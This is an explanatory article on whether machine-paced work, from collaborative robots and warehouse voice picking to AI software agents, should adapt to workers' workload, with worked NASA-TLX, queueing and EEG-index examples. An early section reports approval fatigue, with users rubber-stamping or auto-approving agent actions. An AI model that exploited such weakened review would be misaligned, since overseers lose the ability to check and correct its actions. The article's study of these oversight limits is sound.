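# Should AI systems that set the pace of work adapt to the people they work with?

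## What it means for an AI system to set the pace of work

Machine pacing means that a machine, rather than the worker or a supervisor, determines when the next task begins. On a moving assembly line, the classic example, the speed of the belt fixes how long each person has at each car. Pacing machines in the twentieth century mostly kept one speed until somebody changed it. Robots, warehouse programs and AI agents now set the pace with software, which could in principle detect that a worker is falling behind, tired or under stress, and slow down. Whether it should is an open question for engineers, employers, unions and regulators. Ergonomists and aviation psychologists have worked on parts of it for decades.

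A pace-setting system is a robot, program or AI agent whose output determines when a person gets the next piece of work. This excludes most software, such as spreadsheets, which do nothing until someone opens them. As a rough test, a system sets the pace, at least in part, if work keeps coming or a clock keeps running against the person when they stop.

### Four cases

The plainest case of a system setting the pace of work is a collaborative robot, a robot arm built to share a workspace with a person, that delivers parts or takes them away. In *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots*, Hostettler, Mayer and colleagues (2024) recreated a small version of such a workplace in a laboratory. Each of 16 participants picked Lego bricks from four containers, built a model from a picture and handed it to a robot arm, which came to the pick-up point every 35 seconds. An on-screen timer and a sound indicated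 how long they had left. In one version of the experiment, the arm slowed down when the person stood close to it, but the researchers had built in a waiting time that absorbed the difference, so the pace of work stayed the same. Discussions of "adaptive" robots tend to blur the arm's movements with the pace of work, though the two do affect each other. Hostettler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people near a faster arm felt that they had to finish sooner to keep up.

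Warehouse software paces people more loosely. In voice picking, as Industrial Supply's *Speak to Succeed* (2024) describes it, a worker who fetches products from the shelves wears a headset and microphone. The program names the item, its location and the number of units, and the worker confirms by voice. There is no 35-second clock, and a slow picker gets the next instruction later than a fast one. But the software decides which item comes next, which route the worker takes, and whether there is any pause between tasks. In many warehouses a central planning system makes these choices. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* starts from the observation that this practice erodes pickers' sense of autonomy, and tests a way of giving some of the choices back to them.

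Software of this sort is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time, monitor or evaluate people's work. *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (Martín, Jelenko and colleagues, 2025), a review by eight European occupational safety institutes, uses a list of six functions that such software can take over from a manager: monitoring, setting goals, scheduling, rating performance, calculating pay and ending employment. Algorithmic management need not involve AI or set a pace, since some programs only calculate pay. A robot arm can also time a person's work without managing anyone. Workers face more pressure when a system does both. For example, a headset that waits for the picker's answer sets the pace only mildly, until the same system computes a productivity score from the seconds between answers.

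The third case is planning software that worked out routes and shared out tasks for a network of unmanned vehicles of different types. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) used a simulation in which one operator supervised the network and the software prompted the operator to consider new plans. They compared three rates of replanning and found that rapid replanning could increase workload and worsen the performance of the whole system. Operators who ignored the prompts and imposed rapid replans themselves made more work for themselves and got less out of the vehicles. When Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let operators adjust how often the prompts appeared, the majority did so, but the initial rate had a significant framing effect, which suggests that a default can still influence the pace when people are free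 to change it.

The newest case is software agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks and turn to a person for approval, information or review, for example before running a command, deleting a file or going ahead with a plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents produce actions and output faster than people can meaningfully review them, so users end up approving one prompt after another. With several agents the activity compounds, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and the files they handle. In 80 of them, agents acted on automatic approval, a setting that users accept because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

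Others keep answering prompts but stop reading them, a tendency known as approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability.

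Taking instructions from a machine need not be burdensome in itself, however. For *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the AI runs the whole workflow and calls on the person only when it needs judgement, private information or authority. Their 32 participants did better with it than with an ordinary assistant that they directed themselves, and in a travel-planning task they also reported less workload. But each participant worked with one agent for 15 minutes at a time, which is very different from working through a queue.

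### Workload, fatigue and stress

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to what that person can give at the time. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, argued that workload arises from the interaction between the requirements of the task, the circumstances, and the skills, behaviour and perceptions of the person doing it, and is not a property of the task itself. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected nearly seventy definitions of workload, found none that everyone accepts, and noticed that almost all of them leave out cases where a task demands more than the person can give.

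That situation is the core of overload, which is workload high enough to harm performance or health. Underload is the opposite, when demand is so low that attention declines. Researchers often draw the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U. In the usual account, given in *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, people perform best at moderate workload and make more errors at either end. The data are less consistent than the curve suggests. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites one study in which performance held up over time only at an intermediate load, but adds that other studies have not always replicated the effect. Good performance can also hide a problem, because an operator may keep it up for a while under very high mental strain before tiring, as *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological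 Data* points out.

Fatigue is a loss of capacity that builds up with time on task or lack of sleep and that rest reverses. It differs from overload, and either can occur without the other. A well-rested picker on her first morning is overloaded but not tired if her headset sets a pace of ninety items an hour and she can manage only sixty. A control-room operator who has been awake for twenty hours and has nothing happening on his screens at four in the morning is tired and underloaded. Slower work would help the picker but would probably make matters worse for the operator, since a quiet spell may unmask sleepiness, as *Fatigue in Aviation* notes. He needs sleep or, failing that, something to do. Fatigue and workload also affect each other. The same work is a heavier load for a tired person, and both too much work and too little can cause fatigue, which the literature calls active and passive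 fatigue respectively.

Stress is the bodily and mental response to demands that a person feels unable to meet or control. Hart and Staveland observed that people who judge their workload to be excessive may behave as though overloaded, dropping tasks or hurrying, even when the demands are objectively low. Conversely, a reviewer who approves every request unread may feel no stress despite no longer really reviewing anything. "Approval fatigue" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since much of it is habit, which rest may not cure. Ergonomists use the word "stress" differently. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains that in the international standard ISO 10075-1, "mental stress" means the outside influences on a person, and "mental strain" means their effect on that person.

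The usual instrument for measuring workload is a questionnaire, NASA-TLX (the letters stand for Task Load Index), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. People rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration. Temporal demand bears most directly on pacing, because it asks how much time pressure the person felt from "the rate or pace" of the work. Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100, with a high number on the performance scale meaning a poor performance. The person then goes through the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight, and

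overall workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15.

Suppose a picker rates temporal demand 80, mental demand 60, effort 60, frustration 50, performance 40 and physical demand 20, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Her weighted score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives her 52. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, looked at 29 studies that compared the two methods. She found the simple average more, less or equally sensitive, depending on the study, and concluded that "it seems you can take your pick".

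The questionnaire has gaps that matter for pacing. According to the NASA manual, its designers dropped an earlier stress scale as redundant with frustration and a fatigue scale as irrelevant to workload, so it has no separate rating for tiredness. Hart also doubted that anyone was close to finding a "redline", a score above which workload is too high across different tasks. Dull monitoring work can produce very high scores. A high score is therefore not enough to decide whether a machine should slow down or give the person more to do.

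### How a small slowdown swamps a person

A workload can go from comfortable to unmanageable with little warning. In a made-up example, three software agents work for one reviewer, and each asks for a review every six minutes on average, so the reviewer gets 30 requests an hour, or one every two minutes. The requests arrive at random moments, and the reviewer handles them in order of arrival. Most reviews are short and a few are long, and the agents do not slow down when the reviewer does. Queueing theorists call this the M/M/1 model. If an average review takes *s* minutes, the reviewer is busy for a share *s*/2 of the time, and the average time from a request to its finished review is *s* ÷ (1 − *s*/2) minutes.

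| Average review | Reviewer busy | Average time until a request is finished | Requests on hand, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 75% | 6 minutes | 3 |
| 1.8 minutes | 90% | 18 minutes | 9 |
| 1.9 minutes | 95% | 38 minutes | 19 |
| 2.1 minutes | all the time | no average: the backlog grows | no average |

The term 1 − *s*/2 is the reviewer's slack, and the wait grows sharply as it shrinks. Going from 1.5 to 1.9 minutes adds 24 seconds to a review but makes the wait about six times as long. With another 12 seconds, the reviewer finishes fewer than 29 requests an hour while 30 arrive, so the backlog grows for as long as the agents run. A fourth agent would have a similar effect even if the reviewer didn't slow down, because 40 requests at 1.5 minutes each take up the whole hour and the queue never settles.

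When reviews average less than two minutes, queues form because the timing is irregular. If requests came exactly every two minutes and each review took exactly 1.9, nobody would wait. Real requests arrive in bunches, and a reviewer with five per cent slack takes a very long time to clear the backlog. The 38 minutes is therefore a long-run average, and a reviewer who began the day with an empty queue would typically still have a shorter delay than that at the end of a shift.

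Two of the assumptions are doubtful. First, some agents stop until they get an answer, so three of them can never have more than three requests outstanding, and the delay appears as idle agents. Second, people do not spend the same time on each review when a backlog builds. They speed up by reading less, as the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted, and a manager who watched only the length of the queue would see nothing wrong. Neither point justifies a fixed pace, because a rate that suits a reviewer at nine in the morning can overwhelm the same reviewer at four in the afternoon, even if the agents have not changed.

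### Three answers

One view is that the system should sense the person's state and adjust the flow of work itself, which engineers call adaptive automation. Another view favors adaptable automation, in which the worker can slow, pause or speed up the system without a sensor. Others would set the same limits for everyone in advance, such as a maximum rate or a guaranteed break, regardless of each worker's state.

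Which of these is right turns on four questions:

1. Does a pace set by machines harm people, and if so, does the harm come from the speed or from the lack of control?
2. Can a system reliably detect that someone is overloaded, and tell overload apart from tiredness, stress or boredom?
3. Does a system that adapts actually help the person working with it, compared with a steady pace or one that the person chooses?
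4. Can workers freely consent to the monitoring that sensing requires, and what may an employer do with the data?

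## The case for systems that sense overload and adjust

People with too much to do are badly placed to ask for less. In 1977 the systems engineer William Rouse proposed dividing tasks between person and machine according to the person's momentary workload. In 1988 he argued that a machine should give more help as a task becomes more demanding. He thought it "quite likely" that changes in the help "will have to be initiated by the aid rather than by the human", because the human's excess of work created the need. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) quotes the passage at length as the criteria for an adaptive system.

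Asking for relief is itself a task. A picker who can manage sixty items an hour, but whose headset is set to ninety, has to notice that she is falling behind, decide that a slower rate is worth having, and stop picking to request it. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, expect both overloaded and underloaded operators to neglect this extra step. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, add that operators sometimes decide against calling for automation because of the work it takes to do so. An experiment by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, offers some support. Students who could press a key to hand a tracking task to the computer for ten seconds rated their workload at 73.5 on NASA-TLX, against 60.5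 for students who got the same relief at the same moments without asking.

Rouse's argument shows at most that the system should be able to start a change. A timer or a rule about the length of the queue could do that without sensing anything about the person. The case for sensing needs a further premise, that people's capacity varies in ways that can't be inferred from the work itself. For example, ninety items an hour is a different load for a picker who slept badly than for one in her second week. That premise is hard to deny, but it is much less certain that a machine can detect the variation.

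### From cockpits to shared workspaces

In 1985 Reising described a future cockpit that would continuously monitor pilots' workload and move tasks between pilot and aircraft when the workload was too high or too low, but neither Reising nor Rouse gave values at which this should happen. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman developed the idea further with colleagues at the US Navy's air warfare center. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) argued in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* that adaptive automation offers the best match between an operator's workload and the amount of automation. The machine takes over when demands exceed what the operator can handle, and the operator keeps manual control the rest of the time. Researchers also hoped that handing work back to pilots would prevent the loss of skill and attention that comes from merely watching a machine.

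In 1996, Byrne and Parasuraman set out a theory for using body signals. It holds that people draw on a limited pool of mental resources, that a task has a best level of engagement, and that physiological measures can indicate how far someone is from that level. Body signals were also practical because someone supervising automation does very little that a performance measure could pick up, while heart or brain activity can be recorded whether or not the person acts.

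Mark Scerbo, a co-author of the experiment with the ten-second key, calls a system adaptive when both the user and the machine can start a change. By that definition, an adaptive conveyor could still have a "slower" button, so supporters of adaptive automation need not object to one. They disagree with those who favor adaptable automation about whether the system should ever act without being asked.

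By 2026 the idea had spread well beyond aviation. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, including work on robots and on software that moderates meetings. Only ten of the 50 model any uncertainty about the human side, and most of those rely on coarse traits, questionnaires or how far people follow the AI's advice, with little live sensing. They argue that all the necessary components exist but engineers have rarely joined them into one working loop.

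### The loop, step by step

An adaptive system measures something, estimates the person's state from it, compares the estimate with a target, acts on the difference and measures again. De Greef and Arciszewski liken this to the controller that feeds fuel to an aircraft's engines. The aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the controller has to change its own settings to hold the same speed. In the same way, an adaptive system changes the division of work as the person's capacity changes. The target is a range, because too little work also does harm.

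Such a loop could help the reviewer with three software agents. Suppose the software times each review and compares the average of the last twenty with a target of 1.8 minutes. When the average exceeds the target, each agent sends a request every seven minutes instead of every six. If the reviewer has slowed to 1.9 minutes per review, this gives her 19 per cent slack instead of 5, and the average time from a request to its finished review drops from 38 minutes to about 10. At 2.1 minutes per review, the backlog would otherwise grow for as long as the agents ran, but with the adjustment the average time settles at 21 minutes. While the adjustment is in effect, the agents send about 26 requests an hour instead of 30.

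A permanent seven-minute interval would protect her equally well, but it would also lose those four requests at nine in the morning, when her reviews take 1.5 minutes and she can easily handle thirty an hour. This is the economic argument for adapting, and it gets stronger the more people differ from each other and from hour to hour.

Most of the difficulty lies in estimating the person's state. In *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020) divide this step into cleaning noise out of the signal, extracting the features that matter and classifying the person's state from them. Moghaddam and Alipour add an estimate of how far to trust the result. Their example is a factory aisle shared by robots and workers. A wearable sensor indicates that a new operator is under high load, but the system has only two weeks of data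 on her, so the robot should treat the reading with caution. When the robot's software cannot determine with confidence what a worker's "wait" refers to, the robot asks one question before doing anything more intrusive.

### What sets off a change

Designers still work from a list of five kinds of trigger that Bailey and colleagues trace to Parasuraman's group. The simplest is a critical event, which designers have marked beforehand as demanding. De Greef and Arciszewski, who design for naval command centers, have software step in if the crew hasn't identified an approaching aircraft or vessel by the time it reaches a set distance from the ship. In a warehouse, the event might be the arrival of a late truck. Bailey and colleagues say such rules are flexible and fit easily with established procedures. But the rules don't account for how the operator is doing, so a late truck would slow the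 headset as much for a fresh picker as for an exhausted one.

A fall in performance is more direct evidence of overload, but Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2007), in *Iterative Experimental Design to Mature Cognitive State Classification Techniques*, caution that this trigger is only as good as the performance measure behind it. Many laboratory studies give participants a side task and watch for worse performance on it, which de Greef and Arciszewski consider unworkable in a real job. The main task is often hard to score in progress because nobody yet knows the right answer. If a reviewer started approving items without reading them, a system that tracked only speed would mistake this for spare capacity and send her more.

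Software can also predict workload from a model of the operator. One tool, winCrew, calculates moment by moment how heavily a set of tasks loads a person, on the theory that tasks interfere most when they draw on the same mental resources. Other programs infer what a pilot intends from the mission plan and the capabilities of the aircraft. Such models can predict a peak in workload, which measurement cannot do. However, they describe a typical operator on an expected task, and cannot account for a particular operator having slept only three hours.

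Body signals such as heart rate variability, pupil size and EEG vary from person to person and from hour to hour. De Greef and Arciszewski see two reasons, apart from accuracy, not to use them alone. The body reacts after the load has risen, so the system detects the increase late. People can also show signs of strain while working well, so a system that acted on those signs alone might take work away from someone who was managing for the time being.

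The fifth option is to combine triggers. De Greef and Arciszewski pair a measure of performance with a model of task load, and keep a separate rule for critical events to catch any the crew has missed. Combining triggers makes a false alarm from any one source less damaging, but it also makes the system harder to build and explain. Moghaddam and Alipour add that richer sensing intrudes further on privacy.

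### What the system can change

A system that sets the pace of work can change the order of tasks as well as their speed. *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context*, by Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow, describes a system that the engineering company Honeywell built for soldiers on foot and tested on 13 experienced video-game players in a combat game. When the sensors indicated high workload, the software played only urgent radio messages and stored the rest on a tablet. This reduces the soldier's workload at the busiest moments, but the soldier still has to catch up on the stored messages later.

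A system can also adjust the number of tasks a person has open. In de Greef and Arciszewski's design, either the crew or the software looks after each object on the radar, so the software can lighten the crew's load by taking on more of the objects. Similarly, a system could pause one of the reviewer's three agents. That would cut requests to 20 an hour and the average wait to seven minutes, even when her reviews take 2.1 minutes each.

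*Enabling Improved Performance though a Closed-Loop Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Mathan and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes two ways of changing who does the work: simplifying one part of a task and handing a whole task to the machine. Honeywell's system did something close to each. People searching surveillance images found about 80 per cent of the targets when alert, but only about 40 per cent after 20 to 40 minutes in which few targets appeared. When the system detected flagging attention, it drew yellow boxes around likely targets and left the decision to the person. For a medical evacuation, the software filled in the request from data on the network, and the soldier only had to check and authorize it.

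A rest break is the one change that reverses fatigue, yet it gets surprisingly little attention. Dehais and colleagues discuss helping a tiring operator with bright light, jets of cold air and mild electrical stimulation of the brain, but they don't discuss rest breaks. They do propose a series of escalating steps that would suit a workplace. The system first shows people their own state so that they can act on it themselves. If that fails, it suggests handing over some tasks. It changes the display only when the situation is critical, and takes over only if the person does not respond to any of these steps.

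### NASA's brain-wave loop

NASA's Langley Research Center worked out every step of such a loop in the 1990s, starting with an experiment that Pope, Bogart and Bartolome published in 1995. Electrodes at four points on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and a computer splits the signal into frequency bands and calculates the power, or strength, in each. Theta covers 4 to 8 cycles a second, alpha 8 to 13 and beta 13 to 22. Beta tends to be strong when people are alert, alpha and theta when they are relaxed or drowsy. The researchers combined them into an engagement index:

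engagement index = 20 × beta power ÷ (alpha power + theta power).

If beta makes up 15 per cent of the total power and alpha and theta 25 per cent each, the index is 300 ÷ 50 = 6. If beta rises to 20 per cent and alpha falls to 20, it is 400 ÷ 45, or about 8.9. The factor of 20 only sets a convenient scale. Pope and his colleagues tried three ratios and kept the one that responded most clearly when they used it to control a task. That is a good reason to use the index in a feedback loop, but a weaker one to treat a high value as overload, since a person can be highly engaged and entirely comfortable.

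Every 2 seconds, the software recomputes the index over the last 20 seconds, so one odd reading counts for about a tenth of the result. If the index stands at 6 and jumps to 16 for a single 2-second stretch, the average rises only to 7. The averaging also means that a real change takes 20 seconds to show in full.

In the experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centered on a cross. When a person's index rose above their own previously measured baseline, the computer took over the tracking. When it fell below, the person got the task back. This is negative feedback, which works like a thermostat by counteracting the change that triggered it. The researchers also tested positive feedback, in which an engaged person had to track by hand and a disengaged person had nothing to do, which should drive each further from the baseline. The comparison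 tests whether the index follows engagement. If it does, negative feedback should produce short, regular swings and positive feedback long, erratic ones.

In *Biocybernetic Control of Vigilance Task Parameters*, Freeman (2000) used the loop to control the pace of work directly. For 40 minutes, participants saw pairs of lines flash on a screen and watched for the occasional taller pair. The pairs normally appeared 20 times a minute. If the index fell more than 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread of that person's readings) below the person's baseline, the rate rose to 60 a minute to rouse them. If it rose more than 0.4 above, the rate dropped to 6. Speeding up can also make people miss more of the targets, though. Among comparison participants who spent the whole session at one rate, those at 60 a minute detected a smaller share of the targets than those at 6.

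### Signals that jump and work that comes back too soon

The proponents of these systems found several faults in their own designs. Pope's first version acted on whether the index was rising or falling, so the computer could take the task away from someone whose engagement had risen slightly but was still far below their usual level. Prinzel and colleagues fixed this by comparing the index with a personal baseline, but their system still switched at a single value. O'Hara and Higgins describe how a system changes mode every few seconds when a measure hovers around such a value, which distracts the operator and disrupts the work.

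Two thresholds prevent this rapid switching if one slows the work and the other speeds it up again. Suppose a person's index has a baseline of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and reads 5.9, 6.1, 5.8 and 6.2. A single threshold at 6 would change the mode three times in those four readings, while thresholds at 5.2 and 6.8, 0.4 standard deviations either side of the baseline, would not change it at all. Freeman's design had this middle band, but an index wavering between 6.7 and 6.9 would still flip the pace between 20 and 6 a minute. To prevent that as well, the system can slow the work when the index goes above 6.8 and keep it slow until the index drops below 5.2, which engineers call hysteresis. Moghaddam and Alipour specify it for the distance that robots keep from workers, along with a minimum time in each state.

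Rapid switching can have a benefit. Prinzel and colleagues cite a study in which nine people tracked better when control of the task switched every 15 seconds than when it switched every 30 or 60. But the participants also rated their workload higher, and the researchers concluded that the participants had done better by working harder.

Wide thresholds do not help much if the signal is poor. Mathan and colleagues warn that many brain and body measures vary so much over short periods that acting on any one of them would severely disrupt the task. Their system combined EEG, skin sweat, heartbeat and pupil size. They then had it classify the person's state repeatedly over a period of time and act on the most frequent result. A longer period gives a steadier result but delays the help, so the designer has to decide which matters more.

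The early hand-back problem is more serious, because it arises even with a perfect sensor. Help lowers the person's load, which lowers the signal. If the same signal determines when help stops, the system withdraws help as soon as it works, and the person gets the full load back while the situation is as hard as before. In the reviewer's case, she stops rushing once the agents slow down, her average falls to 1.7 minutes, the software restores the old rate, and she begins to fall behind again. Hysteresis only lengthens this cycle, because the fall in the signal is real.

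Mathan and colleagues solved this by using sensors to help decide when to switch the aid on, but only the state of the task to decide when to switch it off. The software held back messages until the soldier indicated that he had caught up with the stored ones, and it gave directions until he reached his destination. This suits a mission better than a shift spent reviewing requests from software agents, because a route has an end but the requests keep coming. An empty queue shows that the work is under control, but not that the reviewer has recovered. For continuous work, a designer would need another stopping rule, such as restoring the pace in small steps or only after a break.

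A change that nobody asked for can also confuse people. O'Hara and Higgins note that operators often miss changes of mode and may be briefly disoriented when they notice one. Honeywell addressed this by showing an icon whenever the software was holding messages back. A picker would need something similar, or she might think a slower headset was broken. She might also resent the slowdown, particularly if her pay depends on the number of items she picks. O'Hara and Higgins report a suggestion by Inagaki and Sheridan that operators can accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. A slowdown could be either, depending on the picker.

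Moghaddam and Alipour would use such resistance to correct the system. When a worker in their factory aisle repeatedly waves a robot aside at the handover point, the system treats this as a preference about pacing and learns from it over later shifts. Engineers test each update alongside the existing version before it takes effect and can withdraw it later. But if Rouse was right, the most overloaded workers are the least likely to wave a robot aside, so a system that learned only from these corrections would learn least from them, even though they most need a slower pace.

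## The case for leaving the pace to the worker

When software slows a picker's headset, she has less to do but no more control over her pace. People who favor adaptable automation, in which only the worker changes the pace, think this lack of control is itself harmful. Their best-known support is the model of work stress that Karasek (1979) proposed in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain* and tested on national surveys of working men in Sweden and the United States.

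### Demands and control

Karasek separates two features of a job. Job demands are the psychological pressures of getting the work done, such as having to work fast or never having enough time. Decision latitude, or job control, is the worker's potential control over tasks and conduct during the day. He measured it by asking how much skill a job used and how many decisions it left to the worker. The two were only weakly related in his data, so all four combinations occur:

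| | Low demands | High demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Low control** | Passive job | High-strain job |
| **High control** | Low-strain job | Active job |

On this theory, demands rouse a worker to act, and control lets her choose how. If she can do nothing about the demands, the arousal may stay with her as strain. In the simplest version, strain equals demands minus control. Suppose a warehouse picker's job scores 9 out of 10 for demands and 2 for control, so her strain is 7. Software that slows the instructions in her headset might cut the demands to 6, while a dial that lets her set the speed might leave them at 9 and raise her control to 5. Either change would reduce her strain to 4.

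But the two changes lead to different kinds of job. If the software keeps slowing the work, the picker's job becomes passive. Karasek's respondents found passive jobs dissatisfying, and he expected such jobs to weaken people's ability to solve problems. More control moves her towards an active job, and workers in active jobs were the most satisfied. The employer may also lose no output, since Karasek argued that firms could reduce strain without reducing the workload.

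Among the American men, 43 per cent of the most strained tenth reported depression, against 17 per cent of the least strained tenth. The most common jobs with high demands and low control included freight handler, assembly worker and telephone operator. In Karasek's data, more control went with fewer symptoms at every level of demand, which is enough to support the case for worker control. People often summarize his model as the claim that high demands do most harm where control is low, but he found only moderate evidence that an extra unit of demand hurts a worker with little control more than one with plenty.

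A more serious gap is that none of Karasek's questions about control were about speed. They covered skill, variety, creativity and having a say, and he listed control over timing among the things later research should examine separately. A picker with a speed dial still has a repetitive job that uses little skill, so the dial alone may help her much less than his figures imply. The model does suit her kind of stress. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), it applies to chronic stressors that come from decisions within organizations and do not immediately threaten life, and the pace her headset sets is a good example.

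### Delegating to a machine

The idea of adaptable automation goes back to work by Oppermann in 1994 and later by Scerbo. The example in *What to Automate* (2013) is the aircraft autopilot, because the pilot can change how much it does at any time. Christopher Miller, a researcher at Smart Information Flow Technologies, developed the idea by treating the operator as a supervisor who delegates. In *Delegation Architectures*, he points out that people have long got others to do work without directing every move. A supervisor can give loose or detailed instructions as she sees fit, and she keeps the responsibility and the authority that goes with it.

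Miller lists five ways to instruct a subordinate: set a goal, give a plan, rule something out, require something, or state priorities for unforeseen situations. A reviewer with three software agents might tell them to finish a job by Friday, run the tests first, delete nothing and send a summary at noon. She might add that she prefers a delay to an interruption, and this instruction governs her own pace.

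To keep delegation quick, Miller and engineers at Honeywell modeled a planning tool for unmanned aircraft on a sports team's playbook, in which everyone learns most of what they need to know from the name of a play. An operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections. The software filled in the rest or reported a problem, such as a target beyond the aircraft's range. Raja Parasuraman, who had done much to develop adaptive automation, later joined Miller in reviewing its problems. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, they argue that delegation can improve people's awareness of the situation and overall performance while keeping their workload manageable.

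One reason to expect this is that the worker gets fewer surprises. A picker who has just turned the rate down knows why her headset is slower. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation can't save people effort if they have to follow everything it does, so the instructions they give it should determine what it reports back. Having the system explain itself instead can add to the worker's load. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators handle several cockpit-like tasks at once, and displays of the automation's state and reasons increased their workload.

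The same experiment compared software that took over a task with software that suggested a takeover and left the pilot to activate it. When pilots activated it themselves, they understood the situation better and matched their trust more closely to what the software could do. This favors asking people first, but the software still chose when to ask, so the result does not show that people can tell when they need help.

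Letting workers set the pace also avoids the difficulty of inferring their state from bodily signals. Vogl and colleagues predicted workload from a model of the tasks because they considered it infeasible, for now, to base decisions about automation on such noisy signals.

There are many intermediate arrangements between a machine that decides and a worker who decides. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, distinguishes seven grades of authority, which would work like this for a headset:

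| Authority | What the software does about the pace |
|---|---|
| Full | Changes it without telling the picker |
| Inform | Changes it and reports the change |
| Override | Changes it unless the picker steps in |
| Approval | Proposes a new pace and applies it only if she agrees |
| Recommend | Suggests a new pace and leaves the decision to her |
| Monitor | Comments on the pace she has chosen |
| None | Leaves the pace to her entirely |

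If the picker is too busy to answer, the slowdown goes ahead under override, but under approval the headset stays at ninety items an hour. Supporters of override can point to *Teaming with Technology*, a review of studies on adaptive automation, which found healthier trust where people could see changes and quickly reverse them.

The comparison with a supervisor suits the reviewer better than the picker, because the reviewer directs the three agents, while the picker's employer controls the headset. The employer has to give up some authority to let the picker set the pace, and changing the interface alone won't achieve that.

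### Dials, pauses, buffers and batches

The simplest design is a speed dial, perhaps one that lets the picker choose any rate from sixty to ninety items an hour. The starting position matters, because in the experiment by Clare, Maere and Cummings, the initial rate still influenced operators who could adjust their prompts. A default of ninety would probably leave many pickers working faster than they would otherwise choose.

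A pause button stops the instructions until the worker wants them again, but pausing carries a penalty if her quota stays the same. A picker who must pick 600 items in an eight-hour shift needs to average 75 an hour. If she takes three ten-minute pauses and the quota stays at 600, she needs to average 80 an hour in the remaining seven and a half hours. To avoid the penalty, the quota has to fall in proportion to the time she pauses, in this case to about 562.

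A buffer is a small stock of work between machine and person that lets each work at its own pace. In the Lego experiment, the robot arm collected a finished model every 35 seconds. Suppose the worker could put models on a rack with room for ten. With five on the rack, she can stop for almost three minutes before it is empty. If she then works slightly faster than the arm, at 30 seconds a model, she can fill the rack from five in about 17 minutes and take a break of nearly six. If she starts with five but averages 40 seconds a model, the rack is empty after 23 minutes. She still sets the pace if the arm then waits for her, but the machine sets it if the arm leaves without a model and the software counts a miss.

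Batches also let the reviewer choose when to work. Instead of interrupting her thirty times an hour, the agents put their requests in a folder that she opens when she is ready. If she opens it every half hour and each review takes 1.5 minutes, she finds about 15 requests, spends some 22 minutes on them and has seven or eight minutes to herself. When requests reach her one at a time, her free time comes in gaps that average two minutes. But with batches, the average request takes about 28 minutes to get through review instead of six. Batches don't reduce the amount of work, so if each review took 2.1 minutes, she would need more than half an hour to clear the requests that arrive every half hour.

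To deal with that, the reviewer could limit the number of open requests. Suppose the agents pause whenever four are open. At 2.1 minutes a review, she finishes about 23 requests an hour, and each takes a little over five minutes from arrival to answer. With agents that automatically spaced out their requests, she finished about 26 an hour at this speed, but each request took 21 minutes. When she is fresh and takes 1.5 minutes a review, the limit means she finishes about three fewer of the thirty requests an hour, though she can recover most of them by raising the limit to eight.

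### Too busy to turn the dial

Rouse's argument that people with too much to do are badly placed to ask for less counts against the dial and the pause button, since neither does anything until the worker acts. People may also misjudge when they need help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants chose vehicles for missions with the help of software that was sometimes wrong. When they could ask for a fuller explanation of its advice, they did so on 41 per cent of missions, and more often when a mission seemed hard. They were no more accurate than when they had no choice about the amount of explanation. Choosing an explanation is very different from choosing a speed, so this is only indirect evidence about pacing.

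Rouse's argument is much weaker against a limit on open requests. If an overloaded reviewer does nothing, the agents stop at the limit, whereas a picker who doesn't touch her dial gets more work. The limit fails only if the reviewer set it too high. A colleague can also help. De Greef and Arciszewski describe changes that start because someone else notices the overload. A team leader who sees a picker struggling could turn her rate down or ask whether she wants it lower.

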